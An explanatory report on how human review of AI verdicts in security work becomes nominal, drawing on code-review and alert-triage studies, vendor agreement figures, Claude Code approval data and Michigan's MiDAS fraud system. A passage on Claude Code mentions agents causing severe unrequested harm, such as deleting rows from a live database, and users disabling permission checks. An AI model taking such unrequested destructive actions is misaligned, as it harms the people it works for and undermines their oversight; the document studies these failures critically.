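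Models also repeat their mistakes more faithfully than people do, so a deferential model tends to produce systematic errors.

### Descriptions, authors and instructions

Shahriar and colleagues tested the effect of text that makes no specific claim about the code. They gave eight models the same functions while varying the stated author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier security check. Their C and C++ sample had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts.

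The wording of the task had the most consistent effect. When the prompt mentioned that clearing safe code avoids delays, detection was on average 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. A reminder that a missed flaw could cause a breach barely changed detection. An organisation could easily write an instruction like the one about delays in good faith after its developers complained about false alarms.

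The effect of an earlier verdict varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 percentage points higher when it was told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable rather than safe, while GPT 5.2's was nine points lower. The five open models' detection rates were on average 18 points higher when the same code was attributed to a junior developer rather than a senior security engineer. Claude's average changed little with the attributed author because the 12 flaws it missed only under the senior name roughly offset the 15 it missed only under the junior name.

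Greater suspicion did not make the models better at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. False alarms rose almost as much as detection, and precision stayed between 49% and 55% across the author tests. Half of these functions were vulnerable, so flagging at random would have given 50%. In signal detection terms, the context changed the models' criterion but not their sensitivity, as the labels seem to have done in Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment. The harmless functions were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, which made the two unusually hard to tell apart. The models also had to explain their answers in ten words or fewer, which may have limited their reasoning.

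These results are compatible with the asymmetry in *Trusting the Tool*. A model can check a note about line 12 against the code, but "marked safe" gives it nothing to verify. Not every study finds that context matters. Liu and Gao cite a test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models, though the test used only 100 samples.

Removing descriptions altogether would also remove information. In *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026), commit messages helped all three models tested identify what a change does, though the gain was negligible for two of them. Knowing a change's purpose could help a reviewer notice that it also does something else.

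### Where alert investigations go wrong

Tsegai and colleagues tested models that had to find the evidence themselves, unlike in the code experiments, where the prompt contained everything the model needed. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including a multi-stage attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records and then had to escalate or dismiss the alert.

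The study compared five approaches in a total of 6,235 investigations. In the simplest, the model ran up to three searches and then decided. In the second, it chose each search based on the previous result. The third ran three investigations of this second kind and took a majority vote. The last two added a review stage, in which the model either criticised its own decision or wrote and answered questions to check it.

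The simplest approach did best overall but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The approach with checking questions dismissed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert.

The first recurring failure came during the search, when the model treated a lack of records as evidence that an alert was harmless. The approach that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records at all, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal with no records found, and 211 of these (18%) concerned attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so finding nothing did not indicate that an alert was harmless.

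The review stage then introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-criticism corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and the checking questions corrected 25 but overturned 132. In most of the reversals after self-criticism, the model had only reinterpreted the information it already had, without retrieving anything new.

Dismissing an alert ended the investigation, but the model did not search more thoroughly before doing so. With four of the five approaches, it had found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

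Nearly all the attack alerts came from two bursts of web scanning, so an analyst who never received 40% of them could still have discovered the intrusion. The sample was easy in one respect, because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those rules would have beaten all five approaches. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may investigate better.

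### A redesigned investigation

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA. One agent investigates and commits to a proposed verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Dismissal requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search, so an empty result alone is not enough.

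On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the five approaches but only slightly more than the share that were attacks.

Most of the improvement in detection seems to come from how the investigating agent searched and recorded evidence, rather than from the independent challenge. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one.

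The researchers had also adjusted their prompts on 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have favoured AIDA. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario from the same family of datasets. This result is encouraging, but no one has yet tested AIDA on a real organisation's alerts.

### What a log summary leaves out

The workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built at the University of Oslo gives another example of how much depends on the evidence that reaches the model. They compared it with a simpler arrangement in which the model saw only the alert, which said "Suspicious behaviour", and a summary of log counts. Each model judged the same attack 100 times under each arrangement:

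| Model | Summary only: malicious / benign / uncertain | Full workflow: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 |

No model ever identified the attack when given only the summary. The paper's text says all of them called it benign, but its results show that three of the four mostly answered "uncertain". This matters because an uncertain alert can go to a person, while a benign one gets closed. Only Gemma always answered "benign", including for harmless logs.

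With the full workflow, the models identified the attack in 92.5% of runs on average and called harmless logs malicious in only two of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in every run on harmless logs. An organisation that sent all uncertain alerts to analysts would save no work with that model.

These percentages measure consistency on a single attack, so they are weak evidence of how many kinds of attack the workflow would catch. The prompts also listed repeated login failures among the things to look for, and the logs contained 286 failed logins for one user. Tsegai and colleagues' models also had search tools but often ran searches that found nothing, so access to the logs was not enough without a search likely to find the attack.

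### Whether a second model can replace the second person

One proposed replacement for human review is to have a different model check the first model's verdicts. How much this helps depends on how often both models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger between models that are accurate or come from the same developer. If so, the best available second reviewer may also be one of the most likely to repeat the first reviewer's errors.

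Some researchers convert the correlation into an effective number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a ρ of 0.206 among ten models that judged which of two responses was better, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

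The overlap in models' errors depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three vendors had an average correlation of 0.77. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three Llama models and found that the questions all three got wrong made up 35.7% of their distinct errors on competition mathematics but only 0.7% on five-digit multiplication. None of these figures comes from security work.

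They can still show what is at stake. Suppose two models each miss 10% of vulnerable changes, and the correlations above apply to these misses:

| Correlation between misses | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 71% | 2.9% |
| 0.77 | 21% | 7.9% |

In this example, a second model would beat the 54% that Bono's analysts caught if the correlation were below 0.4. The 5% that Anthropic's testers caught would be easy to beat. A second model could therefore do better than a distracted or deferential person, at least at catching flaws visible in the text.

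*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested the idea more directly, by planting errors in code and documents. A second review by the same model and a review by a different model both caught only 41% of the defects that at least one of them found. Together, the two reviews caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by a strong different model, and a weaker model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work in the same context.

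Using the same model with different procedures can also make its errors less alike. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, all five approaches missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, where about nine would be expected if their errors were independent. Escalating an alert whenever any approach flagged it would still have caught 88% of the attack alerts, far more than the best single approach, but it would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts.

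The argument for replacing human reviewers with a second model is weakest when both models receive the same misleading input. *Trusting the Tool* reports a registered test in which six of seven models were swayed more by false assurances than by false alarms, so changing vendor might not help much. Hiding the first model's verdict and the analyser's notes from the second model would remove some shared influences. But neither model could phone the developer or know that the company had promised a customer not to store the data that the new code stores.

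### One answer copied to many questions

A mistaken verdict does more damage when software reuses it. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in compliance self-assessment, where a company answers questions about its own security to show that it complies with laws and standards. Many requirements overlap, so some platforms link similar questions and copy an answer from one to the others.

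The researchers examined the code of CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, two EU-funded platforms for small businesses. The researchers also work on both platforms. When a user saves an answer, both platforms copy it and its supporting document to every question linked to the one answered, directly or through other questions. An AI service can suggest further links. In CYBER-BRIDGE, an AI assistant can also draft answers to several similar questions at once, and the user accepts them all in one step.

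These mechanisms are the part of the paper that rests on direct observation. The size of the effect comes from a formula:

claims per answer ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

F is the number of legal or technical frameworks in use, and k is the average number of links from a question to other frameworks. With four frameworks and three links, one answer supports ten claims. Kekatos and colleagues call the formula an upper bound. They say k is between two and five in practice, which would mean 7 to 16 claims with four frameworks, but they give no data to support that range.

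The researchers also rate 13 compliance tools on their exposure to the problem and place their own two platforms among the least exposed. These ratings are judgments about design, based mostly on public product information. The researchers have not yet measured how often users accept wrong AI answers or how far the errors spread, but they propose ways to do so from the platforms' records.

Copying one answer to ten equivalent questions need not increase the average number of wrong claims. If a user gets 5% of answers wrong either way, about 5% of claims will be wrong whether they copy one answer or answer each question separately. But copied errors come in groups of ten, and the user loses nine chances to notice the mistake.

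The linked questions are not always equivalent, either. In one example from the paper, a "yes" to whether a risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities is copied through two other questions to one about whether products go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Kekatos and colleagues use the example to show how a user's mistake can spread, but even a correct answer to the first question could lead to a false claim about the products. They recommend asking for confirmation when a copied answer would change an existing one, or when it would fill in a mandatory question from an optional one. That would miss a false claim copied into a blank optional question.

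## How organisations come to trust a classifier

Organisations that close alerts unread usually reach that point in small steps. Reports or code changes arrive faster than staff can review them, so the organisation runs an AI classifier alongside its reviewers and measures how often the two agree. If agreement is high, the classifier's suggestion becomes the default and people only confirm it. Later, the organisation closes items the classifier labels "benign" without showing them to anyone. The companies that have published details stopped at different points, so this sequence is an inference from several deployments.

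### More work than reviewers

Elastic, which makes search and security software, pays outsiders who report flaws in its products through HackerOne, a platform for such "bug bounty" programmes. Kakavas (2026), in *Agents vs. agents*, writes that Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 a year in the past, because with LLMs they take almost no effort to write. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, the work grew from 6–16 hours a week to 27–53.

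Elastic built an AI agent that analyses a report for about $2 and posts its assessment as an internal comment. A person still makes the final decision, and Kakavas writes that the company is not comfortable letting AI close reports by itself. But the engineer can confirm or override the assessment from the comment alone, and would save little time if they investigated every report as thoroughly as before. HackerOne also runs its own AI filter first, and Kakavas does not say who checks the reports it holds back.

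Code review is under similar pressure. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

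| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. On these percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, and the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much detailed review as before and approved most of the extra changes they reviewed without comment.

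He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the lost review had not been catching much. However, somebody has to notice a flaw before they can reverse the change that caused it, and security flaws can go unnoticed for years. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8), though the company's records could not show whether the bugs were in old or new code.

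Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said it had become easier. About a third of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

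Using AI to review code did not clearly relieve the pressure. Developers who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, reviewed about 10% more changes, and 14% more comments on each, after adopting an AI reviewer. Bots also submitted more and larger changes to those projects. An AI reviewer that only adds comments gives people more to read, so it saves them substantial time only if they stop reading something else.

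*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents submitted to popular public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a record. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers across 224 organisations were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. This suggests they were paying less attention, but the measure also falls when changes get longer and reviewers leave the same number of comments on each. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61 at the company He and colleagues studied.

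### From suggestion to default

Analysts at Elastic's own security operations centre at first ignored the AI's suggestions, but could later accept them with a click. Elastic reports that when it first added AI verdicts to its alerts, they matched the analysts' conclusions only about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries because triaging an alert themselves was quicker than reading a paragraph that was often wrong.

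The team then gave its AI agents more information, including written instructions for each detection rule, personnel data on high-risk users and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. Agreement rose to 92%. Elastic then added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which analysts can press from a phone. Pressing it assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes the case.

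The early errors kept the analysts working independently. A better classifier removed that protection, much as Bainbridge predicted for industrial plants. The button also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because an analyst who thinks the AI is wrong has to choose another reason for closing the case and can explain the mistake in an optional field.

The analysts' answers then influence later verdicts. Elastic instructs one of its agents to treat the analyst's reason for closing a past case "as the truth". If an analyst wrongly accepts a benign verdict, the agent can later cite the case as evidence that the same activity is harmless. This is a feedback loop like the one Taori and Hashimoto analysed, except that no one has to retrain the model. Good corrections spread in the same way. In one example from Elastic, the agent used past cases to identify a kind of alert it had been overrating.

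Elastic now closes some alerts without waiting for a person to click. In another account of the system, Elastic says that fixed database queries close obvious false positives before AI agents investigate the rest. A fixed query is easier to inspect than a language model, but if it is too broad, it will close alerts for the same kind of attack every time.

Other teams have handed the decision to a model. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. One poster described a team whose LLM assessed frequent, low-impact alerts and passed only outliers to people. Five posts described systems that handled some routine tasks fully autonomously. In a few cases the system could also act, such as by disabling a suspicious account.

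Starting with low-impact alerts is sensible because a mistake on one usually does little harm. But the label "low-impact" is also a prediction. A single odd login might rank low on its own and still be the first step of a serious attack.

### What an agreement rate measures

Organisations usually justify these steps with an agreement rate, the share of items on which the classifier and the analysts reached the same verdict. Like accuracy, it can be high just because attacks are rare. If 12% of items are malicious, as in Microsoft's pool of reported emails, a program that labelled every item benign would agree 88% of the time with analysts who made no mistakes.

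Four hypothetical classifiers show what else readers of the figure can miss. Each classifies 1,000 items, 120 of them malicious, and the analysts make no mistakes. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
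|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 120 | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| Misses half the attacks | 60 | 0 | 94% | 0.64 |
| Recall and precision both 80% | 24 | 24 | 95% | 0.77 |
| Misses nothing, raises more false alarms | 0 | 60 | 94% | 0.77 |

The second and fourth classifiers have the same agreement rate, but auto-closing would let through 60 attacks with one and none with the other. Kappa is low for the program that calls everything benign, but it is nearly the same for a classifier that misses 24 attacks and one that misses none, because it counts missed attacks and false alarms equally. A team deciding whether to auto-close needs to know the classifier's recall, which neither agreement nor kappa measures.

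Elastic's agent agreed with engineers on 85% of 764 bug reports with known outcomes. The engineers had already decided these cases, so the agent could not have influenced them. But Kakavas and his colleagues refined the agent's rules by studying its disagreements with engineers across their full history of about 3,300 reports. If that history included the 764, as seems likely, the agent will probably agree with engineers less often on new reports.

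On an early sample of 300 reports, five rounds of refinement raised the agent's agreement with engineers from 75% to 84% and its precision from 52% to 68%. Engineers had therefore rejected about a third of the reports that the refined agent accepted. Kakavas does not give the agent's recall, but he says it rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If it accepted 30% of this sample, it rejected roughly one in four of the reports that engineers had accepted. On the same assumption, an agent that rejected everything would have agreed with the engineers about 73% of the time.

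The change that helped most was giving the agent engineers' past acceptance rate for each category of report. This reasonably makes the agent more likely to reject reports in categories where most are invalid. It also raises agreement with engineers by biasing the agent towards their usual answer, which could make it worse at recognising the rare valid report in a category they nearly always reject. If engineers had wrongly rejected some of those reports, matching their decisions would repeat the mistakes.

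Kakavas writes that the agent handles most of the volume while the remaining 15%, the ambiguous and novel cases, go straight to experts. The test does not support this division of labour. The team could identify the 15% on which the agent and engineers disagreed only because engineers had already judged every report. Nobody knows in advance which group a new report belongs to. Elastic runs a second AI review and holds a report for an engineer if the two reviews fundamentally disagree, but both could make the same mistake.

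Stellar Cyber, another security company, claims much higher agreement. Its product matched analysts' verdicts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts during customer trials, according to the company's announcement, carried in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*. The product closed 64% of the alerts as false positives, escalated 15% as real threats and labelled the rest informational.

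That leaves about 415 disagreements. So few would be extraordinary if the analysts had judged every alert independently, because experts rarely agree with one another so consistently. The announcement does not say whether the analysts saw the product's verdict first. It says the product closes false positives "before a human ever opens them", so it is unclear how analysts formed an opinion on those alerts. Agreement may also have been easier because many of the alerts were trivial or nearly identical. The announcement calls the study independent but does not name who conducted it, and the data came from reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials.

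### When the analyst has already seen the answer

Showing people the classifier's verdict before they give their own inflates agreement, because some of them will follow it. In Microsoft's trial, Bono's error rates imply that analysts who saw no verdicts agreed with the classifier on about 65% of emails, while those who saw them agreed on about 83%. The classifier was equally accurate for both groups. Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails, but a company could easily mistake such an 18-point gain for an improvement in its model.

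| Deployment | Agreement | Whether people saw the AI verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic bug reports, past cases | 85% of 764 | No |
| Elastic bug reports, live | Not yet published | Yes, in the agent's comment |
| Elastic security alerts | 92%, up from 60% | Yes, though analysts had ignored the early summaries |
| Stellar Cyber customer trials | 99.7% of 138,475 | Not stated |

The rise from 60% to 92% at Elastic's security operations centre is therefore hard to interpret. Elastic calls the figure accuracy, but it measures how often the agents agreed with analysts. When the figure was 60%, analysts were ignoring the agents' summaries, so their judgments were fairly independent. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the summaries and often closing cases based on them. The agents probably did improve, since they had much better information, but some of the 32-point increase may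 have come from analysts starting to follow them.

Elastic's bug bounty programme will face the same problem. Kakavas says that performance on live reports is the number that matters and promises to publish it. But engineers read the agent's comment before they decide, so their agreement with it on live reports could exceed 85% even if the agent did worse on new reports than on old ones. If engineers recorded their own view of a random selection of reports before opening the comment, Elastic could distinguish the agent's accuracy from its comments' influence on engineers.

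According to Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports*, when someone wants to claim "99% confidence", the company first asks whether that means agreement with a human reviewer, correct verdicts on a test set, complete evidence or a model's rating of itself. Splunk's system also needs positive proof before it calls a report a false positive. If the proof is missing or contradictory, the report stays open, so a record of past agreement would not be enough to close it.

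### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code provides rare evidence of how people behave when they can choose how much to review. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many are clicking through out of habit. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it planted dangerous commands, and testers approved most of them, which is better evidence of inattention.

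As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Such a rule can cover a single harmless command, but few of these users had only narrow rules. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

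A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. These sessions produce no prompts, so the 97% approval rate excludes the people who have most completely given up reviewing.

Someone who writes a rule letting an agent run Python without approval is probably trying to stop one annoying question. They may never decide to give up reviewing the agent's work, but the rule has nearly that effect until they remove it. Organisations that auto-close one category of alert after another can similarly lose track of how much they no longer review.

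Anthropic also studied how users' approval habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust but notes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default setting, so some of the rise may come from users learning how to set up the product the way they always wanted it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on autonomy from the start.

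Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. This suggests that some of them had stopped approving actions in advance and were instead watching the agent as it worked. For a long coding task, that could be a better use of attention than answering dozens of prompts. But someone has to be watching the screen, and even then it is less useful against a command that does its damage in a second.

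### Comparing sessions that were already under suspicion

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Severe unrequested harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the classifier (2.4%).

The whole difference could come from grading only flagged sessions. Suppose ten sessions in every 10,000 caused severe harm under either arrangement, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 manual sessions in total but 417 classifier-approved ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both arrangements were equally safe. Sessions that run longer without interruption may well give the safety systems more to flag, but they also give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the classifier look worse. The direction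 of the bias is therefore not obvious.

Users also chose their own mode. A developer working on a live database might keep manual approval because the work is risky, and would have more severe accidents for the same reason. Others may have kept it because they were new and had not changed the default.

The label "manual" is also misleading, because many users have written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt in manual sessions. The classifier-based mode sets the broadest of these rules aside and checks the commands they cover. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed at the time. The comparison can help a company decide what to do about its developers' present habits, but it does not measure how well careful human approval works. To measure that, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random and grade a random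 sample of all their sessions.

### What practitioners say

People in security often say they distrust AI more than their use of it suggests. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports on the 2026 AI survey of 536 respondents by SANS, a security training organisation. Active use of AI rose to 78%, from about 50% the year before, but 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times.

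These figures count only the mistakes that people noticed. An analyst who accepted a false benign verdict and never learned of the error would answer that AI had not misled her. Being misled once in a year of daily use may also seem tolerable given the time saved.

A SANS instructor told Help Net Security that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that a threat is real. Their caution about confirmation protects against false alarms, which an analyst would probably discover anyway when investigating. Missed attacks come from the classification step, where practitioners are more willing to rely on AI.

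Organisations may have become more selective about automating security testing without using automation less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* describes surveys by Cobalt, a company that sells security testing by human experts. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, while the share using automation for low-risk systems rose by 22 percentage points to 47%. Nearly half now prefer a mixture of people and AI, and 78% said fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities. The surveys concern tools that search for flaws, and a company could distrust those tools and still close alerts automatically.

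The Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues studied show a similar split:

| Topic | Positive opinions | Negative opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |

Some posters praised LLMs for removing false positives. This surprised Nath and colleagues, because analysts had worried about missed attacks with earlier kinds of machine learning. One possible explanation is that people notice a drop in false alarms every day, while a missed attack may never come to light. One analyst said an LLM tool had cut average triage time per alert from about 45 minutes to less than two. The same analyst insisted on verifying the tool's output, though two minutes leaves little time to do so.

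### Who answers, and who pays

Each company behind these figures chose what to ask or measure and had less reason to publish a disappointing result than a favourable one, though this doesn't make the figures false. SANS sells training, and its instructor recommended training as part of the solution. Cobalt sells human expertise and found that customers want it. Elastic, Stellar Cyber and Anthropic sell AI products and reported that their own products performed well.

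Nath and colleagues had no product to sell, but their sample has different weaknesses. They could not verify that the posters worked in security. Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than most practitioners, and people who post an opinion usually hold a strong one. The last posts date from September 2025, before many of the deployments described above. Newman and colleagues used a better method, a random sample of one company's developers, but only about 9% of those they emailed gave usable answers. Three of the four researchers also work at Microsoft.

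The people who complain may also not be the people who approve. A manager who writes policy might answer a survey, while a junior analyst on the night shift does the approving. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about a quarter of reviewers called careless AI-generated code changes from newcomers a major problem. The newcomers save time by submitting these changes, which reviewers must then spend time reading.

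### Why people approve what they distrust

The same person can find AI helpful and still have doubts about relying on it, as some developers did in Newman and colleagues' survey. In that survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. Yet 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said its comments missed important issues at least half the time.

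People can report distrust of AI in a survey and still approve its verdicts, partly because the survey question is about AI in general and each approval is about one item. A reviewer who thinks that AI is wrong 5% of the time should still expect the next verdict to be right, so each approval looks reasonable. Her distrust looks reasonable too, because if she accepts 100 verdicts on that basis, she should expect about five of them to be wrong.

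The effort of checking and the harm from a missed flaw also fall at different times and on different people. An analyst or developer with a queue to clear has to spend ten minutes checking now, while a missed flaw may do the company serious harm next year, when nobody remembers who approved it. Performance measures can further discourage checking. One developer told Newman and colleagues about being expected to merge three code changes a week, and others said that managers counted output without allowing for review time.

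Distrust does not reliably change behaviour, even when mistakes have immediate consequences. Participants in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated how accurate their aid was but still followed many of its wrong instructions. Newman and colleagues asked developers what had helped with the problems they met when using AI for review. The answers included custom instructions to make the AI's comments more accurate and shorter comments that were easier to read. Of the most serious problems the developers reported, overreliance was the only one for which they suggested no remedy.

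## Cases in which the human check was removed or had become nominal

Surveys and approval rates don't show whether cursory human review harms people, but courts and regulators have documented the harm in detail in a few cases. The most complete record is from Michigan, where a state agency used software from 2013 to 2015 to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, fine them and collect the money, often without anyone reading the file.

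### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared what people claiming benefits had told the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency with what their employers reported, and classified mismatches as fraud or not. It followed fixed "logic trees" supplied by the agency rather than learning from data. Ruling in a lawsuit over the system, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" (*Opinion and Order Denying Motions*). The case is still relevant to AI classifiers because the system's fraud classifications took effect without review. It is also easier to study because anyone can read the fixed rules afterwards and see why an error kept recurring.

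Before MiDAS, staff at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency decided who had committed fraud, and they were reluctant to make that finding. The consulting firm CSG reported that staff considered it too punitive and advised the agency to change that culture. The agency also needed money. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

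Instead of full automation, CSG suggested that the software propose decisions for an examiner to review, and that an examiner who disagreed should need a manager's approval. Even this more cautious design would have made agreeing with the software easier than overruling it, as Elastic's one-click button does.

From 1 October 2013, according to Government Technology, MiDAS decided cases without human backup. It sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online or 14 by post. It found intentional fraud when no reply came or when the claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software had no way to judge intent, although a finding of fraud depended on it. It usually issued its findings at night, then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant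 did not pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

MiDAS repeated the same mistakes across thousands of cases because of two rules, one of which treated a failure to reply to the agency as fraud. The system reopened claims from as far back as 2007, and people who had since moved or found work had little reason to check for messages from the agency.

The other rule averaged wages. Suppose a cashier earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. The rule spreads the $6,500 over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have earned $500 in each week for which she reported no earnings. In one real case, the agency sent a claimant a notice listing her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, and charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. The court cited evidence that averaging had produced the finding.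 She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while bankrupt, so her case does not prove that the result was wrong. But identical wages for 13 weeks should have made an examiner suspicious.

### How much the staff involvement helped

The agency later rechecked its fraud findings from the MiDAS period. A reversal rate of 93% appears in many accounts of the case. It comes from the first round of rechecking, in which, as Michigan Public (2017) reported, the agency upheld only 1,462 of some 22,000 automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave lower figures for the complete review:

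| How the agency reached the finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 15% of the software's accusations were correct, compared with 56% when an investigator was involved. If the first 22,000 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining automated findings, which would explain why the overall reversal rate fell from 93% to 85%.

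Human involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, but the agency did not choose at random which cases went to investigators. Those cases may have included more people who had answered the questionnaire, which would have given the agency better information regardless of who made the decision. The staff who rechecked the findings may also have been more willing to overturn those made by a discredited computer than those made by a colleague.

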